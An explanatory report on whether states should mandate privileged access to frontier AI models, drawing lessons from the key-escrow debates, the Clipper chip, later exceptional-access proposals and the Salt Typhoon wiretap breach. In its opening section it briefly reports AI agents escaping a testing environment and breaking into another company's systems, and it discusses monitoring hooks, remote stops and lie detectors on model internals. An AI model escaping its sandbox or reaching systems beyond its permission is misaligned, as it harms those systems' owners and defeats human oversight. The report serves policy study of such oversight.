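# Mandated government access to frontier AI systems and the lessons of key escrow

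## What is privileged government access to an AI system?

Privileged government access to an AI system is access beyond what an ordinary customer has, held by a state for purposes such as safety testing, criminal investigation or national security. It can cover the AI model itself, the records of what people used it for, or the equipment around it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks any such arrangement into three parts: the group that gets access, the aspect of the model it can reach, and the style of access, such as sampling the model's answers, inspecting it or modifying it. A safety institute that sends test questions to an unreleased model and an intelligence agency that keeps a copy of the model both have privileged access, but the agency can do far more with the model.

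Most outside access currently depends on the developer's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders can often only query a model, and even then only at the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), by Goyal, Cen and Ho, describes a case in which AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked through seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

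Governments have begun to ask AI developers for more access to their systems. Developers who sign an EU code of practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence and security institute RUSI, describes a 2026 US executive order as providing for a voluntary government preview of certain new models before any other trusted partner sees them.

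### The parts of a running model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. These models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between a network's nodes. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and they usually stay fixed after release.

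The weights are a set of computer files. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting them from theft, describes them as holding months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing in "a compact, executable form". Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run or retrain the model without the developer's permission. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could therefore strip out the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The developer could not recall the stolen copies, just as it cannot recall weights it has published on purpose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once people have downloaded a published model, its developer cannot retract it or observe its use from a central point.

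To serve customers, the developer loads the weights onto specialised chips in data centres. Producing an output from an input is called inference, and demand for it is too large for one building to meet. *CloakLM* describes inference as spread over rented chips, shared data centres and distant regions. A developer that keeps its weights secret therefore already has several copies to guard.

Customers never have direct access to the model's weights. They use the model through an API, an interface that lets a program send inputs and receive outputs. Between the customer and the model are other components, including a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to a conversation), filters, and perhaps a database in which the model can look things up. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines the model by its trained parameters, so the weights are part of the model,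 while the system prompt and the database are part of only the wider AI system. A law that granted access only to "the model" could therefore leave out much of what shapes the answers the public receives.

Providers also keep logs, which are stored records of what users and AI agents asked a model, what it answered and what it did. An agent is an AI system that can use tools and take actions such as creating files. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of four large providers and found that all of them meter each request and can trace it to an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's cloud platform normally keeps logs for 90 days, or 60 days for certain advanced models. OpenAI retains no data for some customers under a special arrangement, so even complete access to a provider's logs would not show everything.

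Providers watch this traffic for their own reasons. Filters inspect prompts and answers and block some of them, and Anthropic's usage policy describes how its staff can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, so a regulator would have little to invent. But nearly all of the mechanisms depend on an honest provider. Ansari rated seventeen of them inadequate, and the other three only partly effective, against a provider that has a state's resources and wants to deceive.

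### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. It suits questions about behaviour. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a loan-screening system approves one group more often than another can measure this from the system's decisions, and mainly needs enough of them. Goyal and colleagues tested this with more than a thousand small classifiers, simple models that sort inputs into two classes. Seeing the classifiers' internals reduced the error in the estimated gap between groups by 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, while more queries reduced it by as much as 0.10.

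White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal states, and often to retrain it. Internal states are the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, and they help with questions the answer alone may not settle, such as whether the model is lying. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on transcripts from four language models and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors with access to one internal layer averaged 0.92 after training on 100 transcripts, while those without it reached 0.90 after 3,000. The advantage is somewhat fragile, since even with full access and all the data, the detectors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training.

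There are degrees of access in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for partial views, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

An outsider can inspect some of a model's internals without holding its weights. Charnock and colleagues explain that a developer can offer some white-box tools through a special API, or invite evaluators to its offices, while keeping the weights on its own servers. They note that this still carries risk, because an evaluator who sees enough internal detail may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Even so, it exposes much less than handing over the weights.

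### Four forms a mandate could take

The mildest of several ways a state could compel access is an evaluation on request. An authority formally demands access for one stated purpose, its experts test the model for a limited time, and the access then ends. Voluntary versions already exist. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, although according to Charnock and colleagues it had less than a week to do so. Under a mandate, the developer could no longer refuse or, presumably, set the timetable alone.

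A deposited copy is a copy of the weights that a state or a trustee keeps outside the developer's control. The holder could examine the model without the developer's help and preserve a version that the developer later changed or deleted. The holder would need enough chips to run the model, a new deposit for each new version, and security as strong as the developer's.

Access to logs reveals more about what people and agents did with a model than about the model itself. It could be as narrow as a warrant for one suspect's emails or as broad as a permanent feed of everybody's conversations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists access to user logs among the field's unsolved technical problems, and its definition of access requires avoiding "unacceptable privacy costs".

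The last option is a monitoring hook, a permanent technical connection through which an outside party can observe a system or, if it includes a remote stop, halt it. Engineers could build it into the provider's software or into the chips. A state can also order a developer to switch a model off, but it then relies on the developer to do so. With a remote stop, the state, or anyone else who gains control of the connection, can halt the system without anyone's cooperation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that a government body monitoring AI chips might learn a great deal about companies and the population, and might gain control over which AI activities go ahead.

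| Form of mandate | On request or standing | Reading only, or also changing | Does a copy leave the developer's premises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on request | On request | Reading; sometimes also retraining a test version | No, if testers work on site or through an API |
| Deposited copy of the weights | Standing | Both, on the deposited copy | Yes |
| Access to logs | Either | Reading only | Copies of records, but not of the weights |
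| Monitoring hook | Standing | Reading; with a remote stop, also halting the system | Monitoring data, but not the weights |

"Standing" in the table means that access is always open, so that the authority needs no new demand each time it looks.

### Encryption, keys and escrow

Much of the argument over these options borrows from an older one about encryption, which converts information into a coded form that only someone with the right key can read. A key is essentially a very large number, and in a well-designed system it is practically impossible to guess. Banks, hospitals and messaging services rely on encryption, but so do criminals, and police with a warrant for a suspect's messages may be unable to read what they obtain.

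Key escrow is one proposed remedy, in which a third party keeps copies of the decryption keys and hands them over when the state shows proper authority. The best-known attempt was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. Escrow prepares for access before anyone is under suspicion. Some countries instead legally require people to surrender a key when the police demand it, which is closer to access on request.

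Exceptional access is the broader term for any means by which the state can read encrypted data that otherwise only its owners could read. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) took the phrase from a 1996 report of the US National Academy of Sciences, where it meant access outside "the intended bounds of the original transaction", by a third reader the sender and recipient had never planned for. The long dispute over whether any technical compromise could give the state such access is called the Crypto Wars, which *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes as a confrontation between state power and the proponents of encryption.

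People compare the two debates because in both, a state asks for access to a system whose security matters to many others. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups AI with telecommunications and cryptography as technologies that private firms developed and governments then demanded access to. National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) finds the same engineering argument in disputes since 1993, that changing a security design for one powerful user creates weaknesses for all users. NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest because it sells most AI chips, cites the Clipper chip in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* to argue against remote switches in them. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of a US bill on verifying the location of advanced chips, replies that the bill's supporters do not want such switches either.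 The comparison is also imperfect, because a stolen escrow key exposes other people's messages, while stolen weights give the thief the model itself.

Some oversight may be impossible without privileged access. As long as the developer decides what outsiders see, a regulator has to take much on trust, including the answers to questions that only internal states or logs could settle. But each new means of access is also a new point of failure. Abelson and colleagues warned that credentials that unlock everything become a concentrated target for attackers, and that the people who hold them may abuse them. Reuel and colleagues accept that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure. Should states nonetheless require privileged access to the most capable AI systems, and if so, in which of the four forms?

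## How did key escrow work, and why was it abandoned?

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T released the TSD-3600, a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls. Few people bought it, but US officials feared that products like it would end wiretapping. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Encryption and Potential Mechanisms for Authorized Government Access to Plaintext* (2016), the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who had worked for AT&T at the time, described what happened next. The government asked AT&T to change the device and offered a replacement for its encryption chip. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had designed the replacement, called the Clipper chip. AT&T put it in every new TSD-3600 and recalled the ones it had already sold.

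President Clinton announced the plan on 16 April 1993. The following February, NIST, the US agency that sets technical standards, adopted it as the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). In the Federal Register, the government's official journal, NIST stressed that nobody had to use it and that the administration would not propose a law against other kinds of encryption.

### Inside the Clipper chip

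The chip scrambled calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Skipjack used an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits in AT&T's original device. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so someone trying every key would have had to test about 17 million times as many. Clipper therefore gave callers better protection against ordinary eavesdroppers.

Government access was built into each Clipper chip at the factory, where the chip received an identifying number, a "unit key" unique to that chip, and a "family key" shared by all Clipper chips. The government split each unit key into two components and gave one to each of two federal agencies, so that neither could rebuild the key alone.

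When two people started an encrypted call, their phones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key for that conversation. Before they could talk, the chips also had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field. As Blaze explains in a later look back, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, this field held a copy of the session key, itself encrypted with the unit key. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives its length as 128 bits, in three parts:

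| Part of the access field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit identifier | 32 bits | Identifies the chip |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Opens the call for anyone who has the unit key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | A short number, computed from the session key and other data, for checking the field |

The chip then encrypted all three parts together with the family key.

An agent with a warrant first intercepted the call and its access field, then used the family key to decrypt the field and read the identifier. The agent sent the identifier and proof of legal authority to the two agencies, and each released its component of the unit key. The agent combined the components, used the resulting unit key to decrypt the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the conversation.

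The unit key stayed the same from call to call, so an agent who had it could decrypt any other recorded call from that phone, including calls made after the warrant expired, unless another safeguard prevented it. Members of the public raised this problem when NIST asked for comments, and wanted the system to enforce wiretap expiry dates.

In 1994 Blaze found that a user could defeat the escrow while the encryption went on working.

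### Why the policy ended

The administration abandoned escrow over several years. By 1996 the chip no longer mattered. That July the administration relaunched escrow as "key recovery", with trusted companies instead of federal agencies holding the keys. It had given up on this too by the end of 1997. Export controls on encryption, the administration's main means of pressure, lasted until 2000.

Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study from Royal Holloway, University of London, concludes that the technology industry's fear of losing foreign customers was the decisive reason the policy was abandoned. The study draws on archives, court records and interviews with eleven participants, including former NSA officials, a White House adviser, industry lobbyists and privacy campaigners.

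Critics first distrusted key escrow because its design was secret. The government had classified both Skipjack and the method for creating the access field, so independent cryptographers could not examine them as they would a published cipher. According to NIST (1994), 213 individuals, 19 industry organisations and seven federal bodies complained that the proposed standard lacked details of the escrow system. The proposal did not name the agencies that would hold the keys, and one member of NIST's advisory board called it "content-free".

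Clipper was also a poor product. Software can encrypt data at almost no cost, whereas Clipper needed a tamper-resistant chip that Blaze described as expensive and hard to build into other equipment. The Department of Justice was the only significant buyer of phones that contained it.

Since the administration had promised not to ban other encryption at home, it relied on export rules. Companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. Many did not want to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker one everywhere, which limited the strength of encryption in the United States too. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years, up from the existing limit of 40 bits, if they committed to building key recovery into future products. Licences would last six months, and a company that made no progress could lose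 its licence.

Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery products, and membership later passed fifty. It is unclear how many members were sincerely committed to key recovery. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA was a founding member, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to everyone's personal and professional lives.

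The companies mainly argued that foreigners would not buy encryption that the US government could unlock, because they could buy alternatives elsewhere. A trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in June 1993, against 133 American ones. Escrow could therefore work only if other countries adopted it too, and most did not want to. France supported the American proposals, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them on civil liberties grounds, and Britain backed away after a change of government in 1997. That May the OECD, an organisation of 29 mostly rich countries, published a policy paper that did not support escrow. The European Commission rejected it outright in October.

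Free alternatives seem to have mattered less than their later fame suggests. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP was free and spread around the world, despite a US customs investigation into its export. But several of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees remembered it as far too difficult for ordinary users. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called PGP "background noise" in policy discussions. Officials worried more about commercial products.

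Congress debated bills for and against escrow but passed none. In 1996, a judge in California ruled that the source code of an encryption program was speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling threatened the export rules, but a judge in Washington had dismissed a similar challenge, and appeals were still pending when the policy ended.

Historians and participants disagree about how to rank these causes. In an earlier study, from 2003, Pednekar-Magal and Shields put more weight on Congress and argued that it would have stopped Clipper if the White House had not. A *Wired* article republished by Columbia Engineering instead credits Blaze's discovery. Jarvis and Martin object that none of their interviewees considered the discovery decisive and that the policy lasted another three years. Blaze himself thought the flaws were fairly minor and that the government could have fixed them.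 Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, was the only interviewee who saw little influence from industry. He blamed the court rulings and public anger over privacy, although McConnell recalled that the policy papers sent to the president never treated the court cases as important.

Jarvis and Martin's explanation fits the timing best, since escrow survived the technical embarrassment of 1994 and collapsed within months of the decisions in Europe. But it relies heavily on memories more than twenty years old, from people who may want to defend their part in events. The industry's prediction also went untested. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at it, and suggested that each country could have held the keys for products sold there. If commercial pressure ended the policy, its failure is weak evidence that escrow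 was insecure, so that claim needs separate support.

### The security case against exceptional access

Eleven cryptographers and security specialists made the case against key escrow in May 1997. Their report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), examined the requirements any design would have to meet rather than the merits of particular designs. Governments wanted access to calls, messages and stored files in products worldwide, at any hour, within two hours of a request and without the user's knowledge. After the FBI's director and the British prime minister renewed the demand, all eleven wrote *Keys under doormats* (2015) with four new co-authors. The two reports make much the same argument, with some premises about technology and others about institutions.

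One technical premise is that complexity weakens security, because new features can interact with existing ones in ways nobody foresaw, and attackers look for the resulting flaws. The 1997 report estimated that a global system would have to link thousands of products and thousands of key-holding agents with police forces everywhere, including more than 17,000 in the United States alone. For every request, an agent would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order, identify the right user and data, recover the key and send it securely, all under time pressure. The group cited Clipper as evidence that even the best designers would make mistakes, because it came from what may have been the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world. By 2015 Abelson and colleagues could also point to the effects of the old export rules. Some websites still supported the deliberately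 weakened encryption of the 1990s for visitors with outdated software, and this had recently led to new security holes.

Another technical problem with escrow is the loss of forward secrecy. A system has forward secrecy if stealing a key today does not expose yesterday's conversations. Systems achieve this by creating a new key for each conversation and destroying it afterwards. Escrow requires old keys to remain recoverable, since the police may ask for past messages. Clipper created a new session key for each call, but it sent a copy along with the call, encrypted with a unit key that never changed. The 2015 report found every known method of third-party escrow incompatible with forward secrecy.

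The 2015 report also notes that modern systems often use a single key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Anyone who obtains that key from escrow can forge messages as well as read them, which would make intercepted messages less reliable as evidence.

Escrow creates concentrated targets that are hard to protect for both technical and institutional reasons. The keys are extremely valuable but must always be available. Security engineers would normally keep such keys offline or divide them among several holders, but both measures slow access. Splitting a key in two, as Clipper did, at least doubles the cost of holding it, according to the 1997 report, and somebody still ends up with the whole key once the police have asked for it. The staff who run the system may also abuse their access for money, out of conviction or under blackmail, and a government may use it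 to help its own country's companies. Both outsiders and insiders later misused wiretapping systems in this way.

The last premise is institutional and concerns which governments should get access. Abelson and colleagues thought in 2015 that this might be the greatest obstacle. If people in China use a British company's messaging app, it is unclear whether the company must give the Chinese police access, or on what principle it could refuse them while giving access to the British police. German and French organisations might not want to use a system that the US government could read. And if each country sets its own rules, criminals can get their software from a country that has none. Better cryptography does not solve these problems, though a treaty might.

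The argument applies most clearly to the universal system that governments wanted in the 1990s and is weaker for narrower systems, as its proponents partly acknowledge. Many companies keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, and the 2015 report accepts that this works tolerably well within a company or a well-regulated industry in one country. At the 2016 workshop, Blaze also allowed that some applications could include exceptional access with acceptable drawbacks. He objected to a general requirement, whose consequences he called "unbounded and unpredictable". Neither report estimates how many extra breaches would follow, and Blaze told the workshop that his field has poor ways of measuring security.

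### "Going dark"

The police argue that a judge should decide, by issuing a warrant, whether they may read something, and that a company selling unbreakable encryption in effect overrules the judge. In a 2014 speech, FBI director James Comey said that investigators were "going dark" because they had the legal authority to read a suspect's messages but often lacked the technical ability. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) lists further arguments from law enforcement: encryption is now often switched on by default, so it protects criminals who would not have set it up themselves; evidence of crime is increasingly digital; and alternative sources of evidence are of limited use.

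At the 2016 workshop, Richard Littlehale, an agent with the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, pointed out that people consider some companies secure even though those companies can read their customers' data and produce it when a court orders them to. He asked the critics why adequate security elsewhere should require that only the user have access. He also said that the police wanted an improvement and did not expect access to everything.

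Critics reply that such warnings have a poor record. In 1992 an FBI unit predicted that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Abelson and colleagues point out that this did not happen and that by 2015 the police had far better surveillance tools than before. Dorothy Denning, who advised the FBI and publicly supported Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau had not had much trouble with encryption in the 1990s.

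The error in the forecast for the 1990s does not settle the matter for later decades. The National Academies concluded in 2018 that the total amount of data had grown so fast that investigators had more relevant data than ever and were also locked out of more than ever. Both sides can therefore cite accurate facts, but neither can say how many serious cases fail for lack of encrypted data, because the figures on how encryption affects investigations are incomplete.

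Some critics recommend "lawful hacking", in which the police exploit flaws that a product already has. The FBI did this in 2016 after Apple resisted an order to help unlock the iPhone of a gunman in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It reportedly paid a contractor $900,000 to open the phone. Lawful hacking doesn't add a new way into every device, but it gives governments a reason to keep quiet about flaws that manufacturers would otherwise fix.

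### Ozzie's divided custody

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, thought that cryptographers had declared the problem insoluble too soon. His proposal, CLEAR, covers locked phones and splits custody so that the police hold the phone and its manufacturer holds the key. Each phone generates a secret PIN and stores it encrypted, and only the manufacturer's private key can decrypt it. Police who have seized a phone and obtained a court order copy the encrypted PIN from the screen and send it to the manufacturer. Trusted employees decrypt the PIN in a guarded vault and send it back. When the police enter it, the phone opens, but a chip freezes the contents and makes the phone permanently unusable.

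This design avoids several of the older objections. It requires no government database of keys, and nobody can use it for remote or continuous surveillance. The owner of a disabled phone is also likely to notice. The design barely affects forward secrecy, because the files on a phone have to remain readable for their owner anyway. Ozzie also argued that it adds no new kind of risk, since manufacturers already guard the keys that certify software updates, and a thief who stole one could endanger billions of devices. Butler Lampson, a Turing Award winner, called the approach "completely reasonable".

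Susan Landau, who co-wrote *Keys under doormats*, rejects the comparison between the access key and update keys. Companies rarely use update keys, but staff would need the access key all the time, and each use is an opportunity for error or fraud. *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* (2018), an opinion piece in Ars Technica, noted that a manufacturer would have to recognise genuine requests from about 15,000 police agencies in the United States alone. The cryptographer Eran Tromer found a way for criminals to trick the police and the manufacturer into unlocking the wrong phone. Ozzie conceded the flaw but believed he could fix it.

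Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, add that a suspect could install an app with its own layer of encryption. They also expect other countries to demand unlocking centres on their own soil, which would multiply the places from which someone could steal a key. They say an acceptable version of the scheme is possible, though not plausible. Their main complaint is that Ozzie described the cryptography but left out most of the organisation around it.

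### The silent participant

CLEAR does not cover messages and calls in transit. *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018) does. Levy and Robinson were both technical directors at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. They did not defend the policy of the 1990s, and wrote that a global key escrow system under government control would be "catastrophically dumb". They proposed six principles. Governments should seek access only with legal authority and a real need, should not expect it every time, and should never have unfettered access to users' data. Investigators should keep up with technology. Access should not fundamentally change the relationship of trust between companies and their users, and the way the system works should be transparent.

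Levy and Robinson suggested adding a silent participant to a conversation as one possible solution. In an end-to-end encrypted service, only the devices taking part can decrypt the messages, but the company running the service usually tells each device which others are taking part. With a warrant, the company could add a police device to the list and suppress the usual notice that someone has joined. Levy and Robinson considered this no more intrusive than traditional wiretapping, in which the phone company copies a call at the exchange. An employee of the company would have to act on every request, which would limit the scale of surveillance. The scheme does not need a store of old keys, and messages sent before the police device joined could remain unreadable to the police.

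Schneier (2019), in *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, called the paper a positive contribution because officials usually demand a solution without describing one. He still signed an open letter against the proposal, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp. Franklin and Thompson, who helped to organise the letter, count 47 signatories in *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* (2019). In the letter, which also appears in Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019), the signatories welcome the six principles but argue that adding a silent participant would violate some of them.

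Its central point is about authentication, the assurance that the people in a conversation are who they appear to be. Encrypting a message is of little use if the software secretly encrypts it for an extra reader too, so Levy and Robinson's statement that "you don't even have to touch the encryption" is true only in a narrow sense. Some apps let two users compare a code that changes when somebody's key changes, and the company would have to disable or falsify such warnings. The ability to hide a participant would have to be in the software that everyone uses, not just the suspect's, so a programming error could affect everyone.

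The signatories also raised the institutional objections. Other governments, including repressive ones, could demand the same feature once it existed. British law would also let officials forbid a company to disclose an order, which is hard to reconcile with a principle of transparency. The British government still kept the principles. *Written testimony of Chloe Squires* describes them as the framework for the Home Office's dealings with technology companies.

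### Eight questions for any scheme

Each of these proposals answers some of the objections of 1997 and leaves others standing, so a general verdict on "exceptional access" is of limited use. The National Academies' 2018 report offers a way to judge schemes one at a time. Its committee included no recommendation for or against access, and instead set out eight questions:

1. Would the scheme give investigators access at the scale, speed and reliability they want?
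2. How would it affect the security of the data or devices concerned, and cybersecurity in general?
3. How would it affect the privacy and rights of suspects and of everyone else?
4. What would it do to commerce, competitiveness and innovation?
5. What would it cost, and who would pay?
6. Is it consistent with existing law and the government's other priorities?
7. How would other countries affect it, and how would it affect them?
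8. Could anyone evaluate and oversee it effectively once it was running?

The committee held that adding exceptional access always weakens security to some degree, and that leaving it out always hampers investigations to some degree. How much a scheme weakens security depends on its details.

Bellovin and colleagues applied the eight questions to CLEAR and reported that for most of them the answer was "impossible to determine". They concluded that it would be foolish to legislate on the basis of such a sketch. This places the burden of proof on whoever wants access, as *Keys under doormats* had done by asking governments to publish precise technical requirements first. Ozzie complained that technologists used claims of impossibility to avoid a debate about values. But more engineering detail would not remove all the uncertainty. The National Academies noted that people can only guess how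 many criminals would switch to unbreakable encryption if ordinary products gave the police access, and how many foreign customers would stop buying American products.

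## What happened where states did require access to communications?

Several countries required access to communications or built it for their own agencies, so some of the predictions critics made in 1997 and 2015 can now be compared with what happened. Much of the evidence comes from telephone and internet networks that contain lawful intercept equipment, which lets authorities carry out authorised wiretaps.

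### The American wiretap law

In October 1994, during the dispute over Clipper, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA. The FBI had argued that digital telephony was making it useless to wiretap people by physically connecting to their lines. According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), a draft order from the US communications regulator, the law requires phone companies to be able to intercept one subscriber's communications, supply the available data on who called whom, and deliver both to the government. They must do this unobtrusively and protect everyone else's privacy. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary phone network.

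CALEA did not need escrowed keys, because a phone company can already hear an ordinary call. The interception equipment is always in place, but each use needs a new legal authorisation. The GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, quotes the main safeguard, which is that an interception on a company's switching premises requires a court order or other lawful authority and must also be started by an employee of the company.

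CALEA bars police agencies from dictating how companies build the equipment. Companies can design their own, buy it from a manufacturer or rely on a third party. Crystal Morin, a former intelligence analyst, pointed out in Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* that the law set no minimum cybersecurity standards for the companies it covered.

### What officials confirmed about Salt Typhoon

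In early October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon had broken into the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The newspaper said the hackers may have had access for months to the systems that handle court-authorised wiretaps. China denies involvement.

Critics of government access quickly treated the report as proof of their argument. The digital rights group EFF wrote that the hackers had apparently used the path built for law enforcement, and called such a breach almost inevitable. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, saw another example of the wrong eavesdroppers targeting an access mechanism. But very little was certain at that stage, and he found the story "weird". He inferred from its wording that the hackers had attacked an intermediary between the government and the phone companies.

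In November, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied "certain information" that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. They therefore obtained material connected with official surveillance, but the statement does not establish that they could use the intercept equipment to start their own wiretaps.

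At a December briefing, a senior FBI official said that most of the people whose call records the hackers took were probably in the Washington area, and that in a few targeted cases the group also went after texts and phone calls, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported the official's statement that the hackers had accessed the CALEA wiretap environment but had not necessarily entered the networks through it. At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had been exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA system.

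It is unclear how long the intrusions lasted. The FBI began investigating in the late spring or early summer of 2024. That December, officials could not say with certainty that the hackers were gone, because they did not know the full extent of the operation. Many of the breached systems had not kept proper activity logs, which makes it hard to reconstruct what an intruder did.

Later official findings were mostly about ordinary network security. In August 2025, CISA and its partners in several countries published an advisory on Chinese state-sponsored hackers seeking long-term access to networks across continents, based on investigations up to that July. The FCC said in a draft order that the Salt Typhoon hackers had exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, rather than previously undisclosed flaws. When it adopted the order in November 2025, the FCC noted that hackers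 were still exploiting some of these weaknesses.

### Did the law cause the harm?

Matt Blaze, the cryptographer who had found the flaw in Clipper, told lawmakers in April 2025 that CALEA had made the hack possible, The Washington Times reported. The official findings support a narrower claim, and whether CALEA is to blame depends on which harm one means.

The call records would have been at risk even without a wiretap system, because phone companies keep them for billing and for running the network. It is less clear whether the hackers needed the wiretap system to intercept calls and texts. Phone companies can read the ordinary calls and texts they carry, so an intruder deep inside a network might copy them without the intercept equipment. Officials confirmed the interceptions but did not explain how the hackers carried them out.

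CALEA's contribution to the breach is clearest for the information about court-ordered surveillance. Police would seek wiretaps even without the law, but it put systems for handling them in every major network. A foreign intelligence service that knows whom the FBI is watching can warn its agents or feed the bureau false information. The mandate therefore gave the hackers something valuable to steal once they were inside, though the evidence that it gave them a way in is much weaker.

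US phone networks had other weaknesses. In the Bloomberg article *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, Gallagher (2026) describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022, which found "major structural vulnerabilities." CISA withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. His claim is hard to establish. One weakness described in the report was SS7, an old protocol that networks use to exchange signals. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used it only for early reconnaissance, not to break in.

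The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) describes another possible route for hackers, unrelated to wiretaps. Three Chinese state-owned phone companies had kept equipment and connections in the United States after regulators restricted their business there, and the committee found unusual internet routing that coincided with notable Chinese hacks. The timing does not prove that the equipment helped the hackers.

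### Compulsory access, voluntary security

The US government made access compulsory in 1994 but still has not settled whether companies have an equally binding duty to secure the surrounding networks. In January 2025, days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that they already did. It reasoned that because CALEA allows only authorised interceptions, companies must prevent all others. It said they were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in. These measures had to cover the whole company, because an attacker could enter through an ordinary office system and then move to the surveillance equipment, much as the FBI official had described at the two companies.

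Industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and a new majority withdrew it in November. The majority argued that the relevant section of CALEA covers only interceptions on a company's switching premises, and only communications in transit, so it could not require companies to secure their entire networks. It also called the ruling vague because it did not specify which flaws companies should fix first. The FCC would instead rely on cooperation from companies, which had already promised faster repairs and tighter access controls.

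Commissioner Anna M. Gomez dissented, arguing that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers and that the FCC should have improved the old ruling if it was unclear (Gomez, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*). GAO decided in July 2026 that the reversal counted as a rule that the FCC had to submit to Congress, but this was a finding about procedure. In September, senators proposed a framework of best practices and independent certification, which would also be voluntary (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

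The privacy group EPIC pointed out that the FBI, which had warned about encryption for decades, was now advising Americans to switch from ordinary texts to end-to-end encrypted messages. Someone who had taken over the phone network, including through its wiretap equipment, could not read those messages.

### A breach on the government's side

Surveillance records are also at risk once they reach the government. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on one of its systems. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the bureau uses the affected networks to manage wiretaps and other surveillance.

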